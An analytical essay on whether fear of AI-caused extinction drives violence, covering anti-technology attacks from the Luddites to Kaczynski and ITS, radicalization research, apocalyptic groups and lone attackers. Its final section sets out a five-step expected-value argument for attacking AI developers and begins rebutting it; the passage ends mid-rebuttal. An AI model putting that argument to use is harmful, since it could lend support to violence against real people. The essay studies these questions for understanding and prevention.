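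American security agencies have begun to use the label "anti-tech extremism", which has the same problem. SOFX's *FBI, DHS track anti-tech extremism as AI backlash grows* mentions an intelligence report that anti-government extremists had prepared to attack data centres. They reportedly wanted to disrupt the government, and AI was incidental.

Fear of human extinction is almost absent from the evidence. None of the suspects in these robotaxi and data-centre cases is known to have expressed it, and it is not among the themes the Soufan Center lists. However, the Center's researchers searched for talk about data centres, so they may have missed people who fear extinction and write about AI without mentioning buildings. The two concerns sometimes appear together in politics. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, has said that no other industry could "cause human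 demise to the level that AI is offering", while calling for AI companies to be regulated as public utilities. An attacker could also hold both concerns. McLendon's trial, due to begin on 10 March 2027, may provide the first detailed evidence of motive in a case of this kind.

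## What does earlier violence against technology show?

People attacked machines and the people who owned or designed them long before AI existed. Many attackers explained themselves at length, so their aims are clearer than the aims behind most of the recent attacks on robotaxis and data centres. Few of the earlier attackers feared that a machine would wipe out humanity.

### Knitting frames and computers

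Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke into workshops at night and smashed machines. People called them Luddites after Ned Ludd, the leader they claimed to follow, who probably never existed. Wages were low and food was expensive during the war against Napoleon. Yorkshire's cloth finishers feared that shearing frames would take their jobs. But Nottinghamshire's stocking makers attacked a kind of frame their trade had used for two centuries. They objected to employers who used it to produce shoddy goods with low-paid, untrained workers, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the accepted rates.

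Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. Luddites shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall, that April. The following January the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for his murder. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, the researcher and film director Thomas Dekeyser says such prosecutions were a change of policy, because earlier European governments had backed guild members who sabotaged labour-saving devices.

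In April 1980, attackers burned and bombed the Toulouse offices of two computer companies, Philips Data Systems and CII-Honeywell-Bull. A militant left-wing group claimed responsibility, but a second group, CLODO, showed that it was the real culprit by listing the contents of a Philips director's desk. Its name was a French acronym for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers. Its members said they worked in computing, and they believed that governments and employers used computers to keep files on people and control them. In 1983 the group bombed a government data centre outside Toulouse. That year it also set fire to the offices of Sperry, an American computer maker, in protest at the US invasion of Grenada.

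CLODO complained that computers did exactly what their owners wanted. One member called a computer "just a bunch of metal" that serves whoever runs it. People who see AI as a tool of the rich and powerful make a similar complaint today. The group said it tried not to hurt anyone, and nobody was hurt in its attacks, though a local newspaper wrote that the Sperry fire could have caused casualties if it had spread.

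### The Unabomber

Theodore Kaczynski taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, before moving to a one-room cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23. The press called him the Unabomber after the FBI's code name for the case, which referred to his early targets at universities and airlines.

Ted Kaczynski targeted people he held responsible for technological progress. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), a paper from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, lists computer scientists and leaders of aviation and industry among his victims. One of them, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, survived a bomb in 1993 with permanent injuries to his hand and eye. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people, none of whom was developing an important technology: the owner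 of a computer shop, an advertising executive, and the head of a timber industry association, who opened a parcel addressed to his predecessor.

In 1995 Kaczynski sent the New York Times and the Washington Post a 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. According to Moen's *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the FBI advised the newspapers to print it in the hope of identifying the author. After publication, members of Kaczynski's family recognised his style of argument, his brother tipped off the authorities, and agents arrested him in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998, was sentenced to life without parole, and died in prison in 2023.

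The manifesto starts from a theory of human psychology and ends with a call for revolution.

1. People need goals that take effort, and they need to achieve a reasonable share of them. Kaczynski called this "the power process".
2. In simple societies, people met this need by struggling for food, water, clothing and shelter.
3. Industry has made survival easy in rich countries, so people turn to "surrogate activities" such as hobbies, sport, research and activism, which do not fully satisfy them.
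4. Complex organisations also need people to suppress natural impulses such as anger and favouritism towards relatives. People who absorb these rules too deeply are "oversocialized" and feel powerless. Kaczynski blamed much modern depression, anxiety and addiction on living in conditions so unlike those in which humans evolved.
5. Technology is a single connected system. Nobody can keep modern medicine, for example, without the industries that supply it, so reform cannot remove only the bad parts.
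6. A small, committed group must therefore bring down the whole system, and must let no other goal compete with this one.

Even if industrial life makes many people unhappy, collapse could be far worse. Before industrialization, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and billions of people now depend on industrial farming for food. The fifth step is also too strong, since governments have taken lead out of petrol and phased out most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer while the rest of industry carried on. Someone who accepted all six steps would still need a reason to think that killing a shop owner brings the revolution closer. In 1971, years before his first bomb, Kaczynski wrote in his journal that he wanted revenge and did not expect to accomplish anything by it.

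In *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), Sean Fleming, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, traced these ideas through the journals, drafts and letters that Kaczynski left behind. He found that Kaczynski took his critique of technology mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the ideas of the power process and surrogate activities from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, and oversocialization apparently from the biologist René Dubos. Many commentators had called Kaczynski an environmentalist because his stated ideal was "wild nature", meaning nature free of human control. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, reads the manifesto as an attempt to stir up "like-minded environmental extremists". Fleming's evidence counts heavily against this reading. Kaczynski did take the idea of wild nature from an environmental historian, but he had not heard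 of the radical group Earth First! until about 1987, after nearly a decade of sending bombs.

Kaczynski's lawyers argued that his beliefs were symptoms of schizophrenia, while prosecutors described his politics as a cover for hatred. Fleming finds little evidence of psychosis and points out that Kaczynski's desire for revenge was itself political, since it was directed at "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment". In Fleming's view, psychology may help explain why Kaczynski became violent, but his ideology is needed to explain why he attacked scientists and executives instead of people he knew and disliked.

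### The attacks on nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might consume all living things and leave only "grey goo". He later played down this danger because useful nanotechnology does not need machines that copy themselves.

On 15 April 2010, Swiss police stopped a car near Zurich and found explosives and 31 letters claiming responsibility for an attack on an IBM nanotechnology centre under construction about three kilometres away. According to *Foiled attack on IBM comes to court* (2011), from the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, the letters carried the name of the Earth Liberation Front, a label used by environmental saboteurs in several countries. The defence argued that nobody had proved the explosives were dangerous. In July 2011 a court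 convicted the two men and one woman in the car and sentenced them to between three and four years in prison, more than the prosecutor had requested, as The Local's *Eco-activists found guilty of planning IBM attack* (2011) noted.

The plot against IBM injured nobody, but attacks by sympathisers injured several people. Swissinfo's *Eco-terrorists jailed over foiled IBM attack* lists letter bombs that wounded an employee at the Swiss embassy in Rome and two women at the offices of a Swiss nuclear organisation. An Italian anarchist network that had demanded the prisoners' release claimed both attacks.

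In Mexico, the group Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish name) began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011. That August, one of its parcel bombs exploded at the Monterrey Institute of Technology's campus near Mexico City. The target was Armando Herrera Corral, director of the campus's technology park. He suffered burns and a perforated eardrum, and shrapnel pierced a colleague's lung, according to Physics Today's *Unabomber copycat bomb injures Mexican scientists* (2011).

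Fox News' *Anti-tech group claims Mexico bombs* reported that ITS published a manifesto that mentioned at least five other researchers and praised Kaczynski. In it, the group predicted that nanotechnology would turn the Earth into grey goo ruled by intelligent machines. Of these earlier attackers, ITS came closest to today's fear of AI, because it imagined a technology that copies itself, outsmarts people and cannot be stopped. But the group dismissed the medical benefits of technology as a trap, so safer nanotechnology would not have satisfied it.

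ITS later became less selective in its violence. It sent its early bombs to particular scientists, though it had already declared that it did not care whether it killed teachers and students. Fleming, quoted by UnHerd, says that ITS and its offshoots later claimed attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece. In January 2019 a bomb at a bus stop in Santiago injured several people who had no connection with technology research, and a group using the name ITS claimed responsibility.

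Kaczynski hoped for a revolution after which people would live more freely, but ITS also came to reject revolution as pointless and to see ordinary people as enemies of nature. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) describes this current, known as eco-extremism, as misanthropic and nihilistic. Its followers want revenge on the "hypercivilised", people they consider parts of the technological system, and they do not expect to win.

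Claims by ITS need the same caution as other accusations. In 2017 the group said it had killed a student on the campus of Mexico's national university, but a court later convicted her boyfriend of the murder. An organisation that wants to seem powerful has a reason to take credit for other people's crimes, so its claims are not a reliable count of its attacks.

### How close are these beliefs to fear of AI?

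Lubrano finds three recurring fears in the history of resistance to technology: that it will take people's livelihoods, that it will cut them off from nature and one another, and that it will endanger humanity's existence. The Luddites are his example of the fear about livelihoods. He argues that the most violent strain of resistance has grown out of the fear for humanity's existence. AI risk beliefs also concern human existence, so they look related to anti-technology extremism.

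The resemblance weakens when the beliefs are compared in detail. In Lubrano's account, anti-technology extremists share four things:

- They see all modern technology as one "megamachine" that has to be dismantled.
- They want to preserve nature and humanity as they understand them.
- They expect an apocalypse that will sweep away the existing order.
- They favour leaderless attacks that hasten the collapse of civilization.

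Like Lubrano's extremists, people who fear extinction from AI want to preserve humanity, and many expect a catastrophe soon. But most of them reject the first and last items, and they hope to prevent the catastrophe, whereas the extremists expect it to bring down a world they hate.

Fleming suggests telling such views apart by asking what new fact would make someone welcome the technology. He argues that a radical environmentalist might accept technology that solved climate change, but that no comparable fact would have changed Kaczynski's mind, since he admitted that planning might one day solve environmental problems and still wanted the system destroyed. Most people worried about AI risk are more like the environmentalist. A reliable way to keep advanced AI under human control would remove their main objection, and many would then be glad to use it. Kaczynski would have seen obedient AI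 that provided for everyone as another disaster, because it would leave people with even less to struggle for.

Kaczynski and people who oppose AI because it might kill billions also disagree about mass death. He accepted that the world's population would fall if industry collapsed, and in 2009 he wrote that he would prefer a thousandth as many people, which would have been fewer than seven million. Someone who fears billions of deaths from AI has no reason to want this outcome.

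Kaczynski's ideas partly overlap with beliefs about AI risk. One passage in his manifesto describes people coming to depend on intelligent machines so heavily that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and a friend of Gelernter, quoted the passage in a widely read Wired essay in 2000. He called the bombings murderous but reluctantly saw some merit in the passage's reasoning, and he proposed giving up certain lines of research. In his 2016 book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski went further and argued that competition between powerful organisations and technologies would eventually destroy most complex life. Many AI safety researchers also blame a competitive race for the danger, but they usually conclude that governments should agree on limits, whereas Kaczynski thought such control impossible.

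A person who fears AI and has lost all hope in laws and treaties might find Kaczynski's argument against reform persuasive without sharing his love of wilderness. Fear of AI could plausibly lead to anti-technology extremism in this way, but there is little evidence so far that it has. There appears to be no public evidence that the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had read Kaczynski.

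Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had read Kaczynski's manifesto. In an online review in early 2024, he wrote that Kaczynski was rightly imprisoned but was also a political revolutionary. Mangione's alleged target had nothing to do with building AI. ICCT also gives two examples from the far right. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied parts of the manifesto, and the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 quoted its criticism of the left. Neither attacked technology, and Kaczynski himself rejected racism and called Nazism a "kook ideology". The fact that an attacker had read Kaczynski is therefore weak evidence of why they became violent.

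Labels can hide these differences. On the publisher's page for Lubrano's book, the historian Richard English says that anti-technology extremism includes both the Unabomber and "contemporary activists who oppose AI". Lubrano distinguishes between the two. He also calls the extremists a fringe and warns that treating them as a threat to society's survival could reinforce their beliefs.

### What the attacks achieved

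None of these attacks stopped a technology. Some employers in the Midlands raised wages for a while after the Luddite raids, but the textile industry kept mechanising. Computing expanded enormously during Kaczynski's 17 years of bombing. IBM's centre opened in May 2011 while the three plotters were in custody awaiting trial.

In Mexico, the bombed campus closed for a day and installed metal detectors. Later that year, another professor suffered minor burns from a suspicious letter meant for a colleague, Gizmodo reported, though officials had not linked the letter to ITS at the time of the report. Researchers in the United States told reporters they were being careful with their post but were not very worried, and one compared the risk to driving to work. A Mexican science journalist thought the government had harmed the field more than the attacks had, by breaking up a leading nanotechnology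 laboratory in an administrative dispute. Nobody seems to have counted the scientists who changed subjects or the students who chose other careers, so a small effect on research could have gone unnoticed.

Kaczynski's manifesto has been translated into more than a dozen languages, and few political essays by unknown authors have had so many readers. Newspapers would hardly have printed it without the bombs. But publication led directly to his arrest, and its readers have not formed the single-minded movement he wanted. Some anarchists admired him at first, then condemned him as authoritarian or reactionary. There appears to be no polling on whether the manifesto made the public more hostile to technology.

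Environmentalists took some of the blame for the Unabomber's crimes, although he had never joined their movement. After an anti-government extremist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, left-wing commentators blamed the Republican Party and the gun lobby. According to Fleming, conservatives retaliated that autumn by blaming environmentalists for the Unabomber, and one television host compared the manifesto to a book by Vice President Al Gore. In Mexico, the ETC Group, which campaigns against unregulated nanotechnology, condemned bombs sent in opposition to nanotechnology research.

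Sabotage of computers has probably also become harder to defend in public. Dekeyser argues that CLODO could present computers as instruments of the state and big business because few people owned one in the early 1980s. Today almost everyone uses the same systems. When the Volcano Group, a network of saboteurs active around Berlin, cut the power to a Tesla factory in March 2024, the outage also affected 6,500 homes.

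The attackers fared very differently. Courts sentenced some Luddites to hang and Kaczynski to life in prison, but nobody has ever publicly identified a member of CLODO.

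## Do beliefs about catastrophe lead people to violence?

Beliefs about catastrophe rarely lead to violence on their own. Many more people expect a disaster, or even approve of violence to prevent one, than attack anybody. Most research on how attackers differ from the rest concerns jihadist terrorists and religious sects, so it is an imperfect guide to people who fear AI.

### Opinion and action

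After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several theorists described the path to terrorism as a staircase or a series of stages, with a grievance at the bottom and an attack at the top. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) objected that these theorists said little about the crucial step from holding a radical belief to acting on it. They proposed two pyramids instead, each with most people at the base and very few at the top.

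| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | People who feel a personal moral duty to use violence | Terrorists, who break the law to attack civilians |
| Third | Justifiers, who approve of violence for the cause | Radicals, who break the law for the cause |
| Second | Sympathizers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence | Activists, who work for the cause legally |
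| Base | People who do not care about the cause | People who do nothing for it |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high level in one is a poor predictor of someone's level in the other. In polls that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That was about 50,000 adults in each country, while perhaps hundreds had taken part in jihadist violence. McCauley and Moskalenko concluded that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. The estimate is rough, but other extreme behaviour shows a similar gap between thought and action. For example, about 45% of college students report suicidal thoughts, but only 5% ever attempt suicide.

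Some people commit political violence without first holding radical ideas. They may want revenge, status or an escape from personal trouble, or they may follow a friend into a violent group and adopt its ideology later.

Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and wants a treaty to stop it counts in this scheme as only a sympathizer. Members of PauseAI are activists. Stop AI's protesters count as radicals because they break the law, and an arsonist who burned an empty office would also count as one. The action pyramid therefore doesn't separate civil disobedience from sabotage, a distinction that matters a great deal in arguments over AI protest.

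Protest might still lead to violence. In *Measuring Political Mobilization* (2009), Moskalenko and McCauley asked American and Ukrainian students and a representative panel of Americans what they would be willing to do for a cause. Willingness to protest legally was correlated with willingness to take illegal or violent action, but the two were distinct. They found only mixed support for the popular "conveyor belt" idea that activism leads to radicalism. Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, studied at university and had jobs. Protest may have given them another outlet, or people drawn to violence may not be interested in protesting.

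Fear of a catastrophe may influence opinion more than action. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) lists perceived external threats among the things that raise public support for political violence. It gives a different list of what moves individuals to take part, including personal and political grievances, love for friends who are already radical, and social disconnection. If this is right, fear of AI could make violence acceptable to more people, while other factors determine who commits it.

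### Needs, narratives and networks

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that people are drawn to violence not only by their beliefs but also by a need everyone has, to matter and be respected by others. In *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues (2014) call the effort to meet this need the "quest for significance". Humiliation, the threat of it, or a chance of glory can arouse the quest. One of their examples is Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. He was unemployed and had dropped out of college, and his uncles called his family losers.

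Most people who feel humiliated do not become violent. In this account, violence also requires a narrative that presents it as the way to matter, and a network of people who share that narrative and honour those who act on it. As people become more committed, competing aims such as safety and family matter less to them. A member of the Tamil Tigers' suicide squads in Sri Lanka told the researchers, "I had no value for my life."

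*Radicalization Leading to Violence* (2019) tested the model in four countries. Among 470 Canadians, those who felt more detached from society expressed more support for political violence, and those who supported it were more willing to join a radical group. Surveys in Pakistan and Spain showed the same pattern, as did an experiment in which the researchers made Americans feel alienated. But all four studies measured only attitudes, and the measure of willingness to join a radical group was loose. It consisted of two statements, and an admirer of Martin Luther King could agree with the one about supporting a group that would defy the law for its principles.

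The theory is also so broad that it fits almost any motive. Kruglanski and colleagues treat revenge, feminism and love of a leader as forms of the same quest. McCauley and Moskalenko could not see how it differed from an older theory that people become aggressive when they have less status than they think they should. They added that security officials would find it easier to look for grievances and contact with militants.

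Lone attackers are particularly hard to explain with a model that treats narrative and network as separate factors, because they may have no network. In *Socioideology*, Ellenberg and Kruglanski (2026) merge the two factors into one, since they regard ideology and social influence as inseparable. They think this helps to explain lone actors, young offenders and people with several contradictory ideologies at once. Their evidence is a review of earlier research and an exploratory analysis of a European survey, so the revision still needs a direct test.

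Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, praised the warrior and the martyr in a post about AI, which could express a wish to matter. But too little is public about his life to say whether he had suffered a humiliation. His known network also fits the model badly, because both protest groups whose forums he used had rules against violent talk.

### Groups that expect the end of the world

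Scholars of religion use the word millennialism for the belief that a collective salvation is coming soon. In *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, Wessinger (2000) distinguishes two main forms. Catastrophic millennialists think the world is so corrupt that it must end violently before a better one can begin. Progressive millennialists think people can build the better world by working according to a divine or superhuman plan.

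Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, at first expected progressive millennialism to be peaceful. She changed her mind after colleagues applied the category to Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about 30 million people starved, and to the Khmer Rouge, whose rule killed about two million Cambodians. Calling these communist governments millennial movements stretches the term, but if the comparison holds, movements that hoped to create a perfect society have killed far more people than those that expected doom.

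In *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024), she sorts the groups involved in violence by their situation when it happened:

- **Fragile groups** turn to violence because internal problems and outside pressure threaten their most important goal. Her main example is Jonestown in Guyana, where more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died in 1978.
- **Assaulted groups** come under attack because outsiders think them dangerous. Federal agents twice assaulted the Branch Davidians' home near Waco, Texas, in 1993, and 76 people died there on the last day of the siege.
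- **Revolutionary movements** believe that violence will bring about the new world. She puts al-Qaeda in this category.

Wessinger's central claim is that a group that expects catastrophe becomes dangerous when it feels persecuted and also thinks it is failing to reach its goal. Police pressure can therefore cause the violence it is meant to prevent. In 1996, the FBI kept the pressure low during an 81-day standoff with the Montana Freemen, an armed group that wanted to overthrow the federal government. Agents offered terms that let the Freemen continue their struggle in court, and the standoff ended peacefully. Wessinger was one of the scholars advising the FBI, so she is not a neutral judge of that success, but the outcome was far better than at Waco, where the 1993 siege ended in dozens of deaths.

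The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a doomsday group that attacked outsiders. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing at least a dozen people and injuring thousands. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) attributes the attack to apocalyptic beliefs combined with a charismatic leader fixated on enemies.

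The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members of Aum Shinrikyo, told the writer Lawrence Shainberg that other groups only waited for the end of the world, while Aum tried to cause it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that ordinary people were hopelessly defiled and that killing them was compassionate because it improved their next life. CESNUR's *Killing Fields*, a critical review from a research centre on new religions, lists this "killing to heal" among Lifton's characteristics of world-destroying cults, along with total submission to a guru and a vision of destruction that renews the world. Even in Aum, most ordinary members did not know about the group's weapons.

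Lifton and Wessinger disagree about how much outside pressure contributed to Aum's violence. Wessinger stresses that relatives, reporters and the police made members feel besieged, although she also blames Asahara for setting impossible recruitment targets and making a prophecy that had to come true. Lifton thinks Asahara was a megalomaniac from the beginning and broke down when he began to lose control of his surroundings. Aum already faced criticism in 1989, when it murdered a lawyer who was investigating it, along with his wife and baby, so the early killings do not show which of them is right.

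Five conditions recur in these accounts: a near deadline, a role for believers in bringing about or preventing the end, a named enemy, isolation from outsiders, and a feeling of persecution. No single condition is enough to lead to violence. For example, thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, they went home disappointed, and some later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Believers may also place the end near enough to give their efforts a purpose but too far off to disrupt their work and families. Wessinger stresses that many millennial movements do no harm.

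Scholars identified these conditions mainly by studying groups that had ended in violence. Peaceful groups that felt just as persecuted and isolated would have attracted less attention, so nobody knows how well the conditions predict violence.

### Lone attackers and mental illness

Mental illness is not unusually common among terrorists as a whole, but it often is among those who act alone. *Radicalisation in adolescents* describes a review in which the rate of mental health problems ranged from zero to 57% across samples of radicalized adults. When the reviewers pooled samples of known size, 14.4% of the 1,705 people had a confirmed diagnosis. That is close to the World Health Organization's estimate that about one person in eight worldwide has a mental disorder.

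Public sources probably miss some diagnoses. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a later review, notes that the pooled rate was about 17% in studies with access to closed records and 10% in those using open sources. The later review found somewhat higher rates but concluded that the evidence does not support a general link between mental disorder and terrorism.

The terrorism researchers Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with 448 who had acted in groups. The odds of past mental illness were 13.5 times as high among the lone actors, according to *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*. The difference in percentages is smaller than this ratio of odds suggests. If a third of the lone actors had such a history, for example, 3% to 4% of the group members would have had one, making it about nine times as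 common among the lone actors.

The study compares terrorists only with other terrorists, so it cannot show how much mental illness raises a person's chance of becoming one. Armed groups may also reject recruits who seem unstable, leaving them to act alone.

*The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with the general public, using a survey of 2,108 people, only 706 of whom answered the most sensitive questions directly. The attackers were more likely to have a diagnosed mental disorder. They were also more likely to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse and military experience, and to be without a job. They were less likely to have children or to have been to university. The comparison is imperfect because members of the public described themselves, whereas researchers reconstructed the attackers' lives from records.

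These problems often occur together, which makes it hard to say which of them matters. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* examines the gunman who attacked Aarhus University in Denmark in 1994. He had several grievances, a deprived background, a long history of rejection, violent fantasies and signs of depression. Even with a detailed account of his life, the researchers could not determine how much his mental health had contributed.

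McCauley and Moskalenko suggest there are two types of lone attacker. The "disconnected-disordered" type has a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems and some experience with weapons. They place Theodore Kaczynski in this group. Sean Fleming found little evidence that Kaczynski was psychotic, but depression and loneliness are enough to fit the type. The "caring-compelled" type is socially connected and mentally well but feels other people's suffering so strongly that stopping it becomes a personal duty. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who sent anthrax threats to American abortion clinics and traced his decision to holding his stillborn granddaughter.

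The second type is harder to reconcile with the two pyramids, because these people's radical opinions do seem to lead them to act. This type may be very rare, but it is the most relevant to AI, since someone who vividly imagines everyone dying can feel for every living person as a victim. Moreno-Gama cannot yet be assigned to either type, because his lawyer's claim that he was psychotic remains untested.

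### The arithmetic of warning signs

Most people who show even a very good warning sign would be harmless, because attackers are so rare. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate.

Suppose that 10 million people believe AI may cause human extinction, and that one in a million of them will attack someone. A warning sign that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else would flag nine of the 10 attackers, along with about 100,000 people who would not attack anyone. Only about one in 11,000 people flagged would be an attacker. With a tenth as many false alarms, that would still be only about one in 1,100. For half of the people flagged to be attackers, the sign could wrongly flag no more than nine people.

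No known sign of future violence is nearly this accurate. Unemployment and past convictions are far too common to predict it, and many people who post angrily about AI never become violent.

The same arithmetic applies to mental illness. *Radicalisation in adolescents* cites a study in which 8% of lone-actor terrorists had schizophrenia. If 8% of the attackers in the illustration have schizophrenia, and 1% of the believers do, then a believer with schizophrenia has an eight in a million chance of attacking. This is eight times the average risk, but almost all believers with schizophrenia would still never attack anyone.

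This arithmetic is a reason not to screen large numbers of people for their beliefs or diagnoses, but warning signs can still be useful. A friend who hears someone talk about a weapon and a particular victim has much stronger evidence than a list of traits can provide.

### Which conditions apply to fear of AI?

AI risk beliefs most resemble what Wessinger calls "avertive apocalypticism", in which believers expect a catastrophe but think they can prevent it. This belief alone does not determine how they will try to prevent it. Some Catholic groups have prayed the rosary, while other believers have used violence. Wessinger's most extreme example is the Nazis, who justified genocide by claiming that Jews would otherwise destroy the Germans.

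| Condition | Is it present among people with AI risk beliefs? |
|---|---|
| Near deadline | Often. Some expect disaster within a few years, but others think it decades away or unlikely. |
| Role for the believer | Yes. Most think people can prevent the disaster, usually through research, laws or treaties. |
| Named enemy | Partly. A few companies and executives are easy to identify, but many believers work for them. |
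| Isolation | Rarely. Most have ordinary jobs and argue with their critics in public. The Zizians were an exception. |
| Felt persecution | Sometimes. Campaigners complain of smears, but they can still protest and lobby. |
| Promised paradise for the violent | No. Human extinction would bring no better world, and no doctrine rewards those who kill to prevent it. |

Something like Aum Shinrikyo is unlikely among people who fear AI, because they have no closed group or guru. They also attach probabilities to their beliefs and revise them in public, whereas Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, could not admit a mistake without losing his authority. But one person could still carry out an attack without a commune or a leader.

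Violence does not require a promised paradise either. Kruglanski and colleagues point out that Japan's kamikaze pilots, judging by their letters home, did not expect a heavenly reward but feared the shame that refusing would bring on them and their families. Someone who believes that everyone they love is about to die may feel a similar pressure to act.

Wessinger's point about failing goals may be the most relevant to AI. People who want to stop advanced AI have watched companies release stronger and stronger systems, and some may conclude that lawful methods have failed. Moreno-Gama's message that it was "close to midnight" and time to act combined a deadline with a personal role. Many other campaigners have seen the same lack of progress but responded by organising more protests.

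### Surveys of AI fears and support for violence

Surveys show that worry about AI is common. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults, and 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreeing with that statement takes much less conviction than expecting to die, but even a small fraction of those who agree would be millions of people, very few of whom have attacked anyone.

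Few studies measure fears about AI and support for violence together. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, quotes a 2026 journal study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This is the most direct evidence so far, but it concerns technology in general, so people who fear losing a job to a robot and people who fear extinction would both count as fearful. The association also does not show that fear leads to support for violence, since people who distrust every powerful institution might both fear technology and approve of violence.

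Researchers acknowledge the shortage of evidence. In July 2026 *Global Extremism Papers*, a journal of George Washington University's Program on Extremism, called for studies of hostility to AI as a cause of extremist mobilization. Its editors complained that threats involving AI and extremism are "asserted more often than they are measured".

A better survey would include separate questions about extinction, jobs and corporate power, and about particular acts instead of "violence" in general. It would also be repeated with the same people to see whether fear grows before approval of violence does. No survey could measure attacks themselves. If one in a million believers carried out an attack, a survey of 10,000 believers would have about a 1% chance of including an attacker.

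## Can the aim of preventing extinction justify violence?

Even if AI really does threaten to kill everyone, it does not follow that violence to prevent this would be right, though someone who expects extinction might conclude that it would be. The best-known writers on extinction risk reject that conclusion, but they disagree about why, and some of their reasons are stronger than others.

### The argument and its critics

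The worrying argument has five steps.

1. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them.
2. Even a tiny cut in its probability is therefore worth more than avoiding an ordinary harm, such as one person's death.
3. Attacking a certain person or company would cut that probability.
4. An act is permissible if its expected benefit, averaged over all the possible outcomes according to their probability, exceeds its expected harm.
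5. The attack is therefore permissible.

Many effective altruists accept the first two steps. These views are especially common among longtermists, who believe that improving the very long-run future is one of the most important moral tasks. The fourth step is a simple form of consequentialism, which judges acts only by their results.

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), the intellectual historian Émile Torres attacks this way of thinking and writes that longtermists give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimize future atrocities. Torres is mainly accusing them of neglect, and criticizes Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy funder of AI safety work, for not counting climate change as a risk to humanity's existence.

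The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing helped inspire effective altruism, came closer to warning about violence in *The Hinge of History* (2021). He credited Torres with the point that focusing on extinction can make other problems seem small while "providing a rationale for doing almost anything to increase our odds of surviving". He noted that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. Singer did not accuse today's longtermists of being willing to commit atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx had not foreseen what others would do in his name. He advised favoring ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now.

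Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Singer's warning would count against almost any serious moral cause. One pointed out that the suffering of billions of farm animals, which Singer has spent decades publicising, could also be used to excuse atrocities. The same reader had never seen a prominent researcher on extinction risk recommend violence. Both sides can be right, since a true belief may still lead a few people to do harm. Singer's warning therefore doesn't refute the first two steps. The argument's weaknesses are its claims that an attack would reduce the risk and that an attack is permissible if its expected benefits outweigh its harms.

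### Where the arithmetic breaks

If killing one person cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, given a population of 8 billion. One death looks small by comparison, so the argument for violence can seem persuasive.

The calculation assumes that the attack reduces the danger, but an attack could also increase it, for example by making companies more secretive or discrediting people who call for regulation. Suppose the attack reduces the danger with probability *p* and otherwise increases it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is then 8,000 × *p* − 8,000 × (1 − *p*). The table leaves out the victim's death.

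| Probability that the act helps | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,600 |
| 0.51 | 160 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.49 | −160 |
| 0.40 | −1,600 |

A difference of two percentage points turns a gain of 160 lives into a loss of 160. Nobody can predict the political effects of an assassination that precisely. If backfiring would do three times as much harm as success would do good, the act would need more than a 75% chance of success for its expected good to exceed its expected harm.

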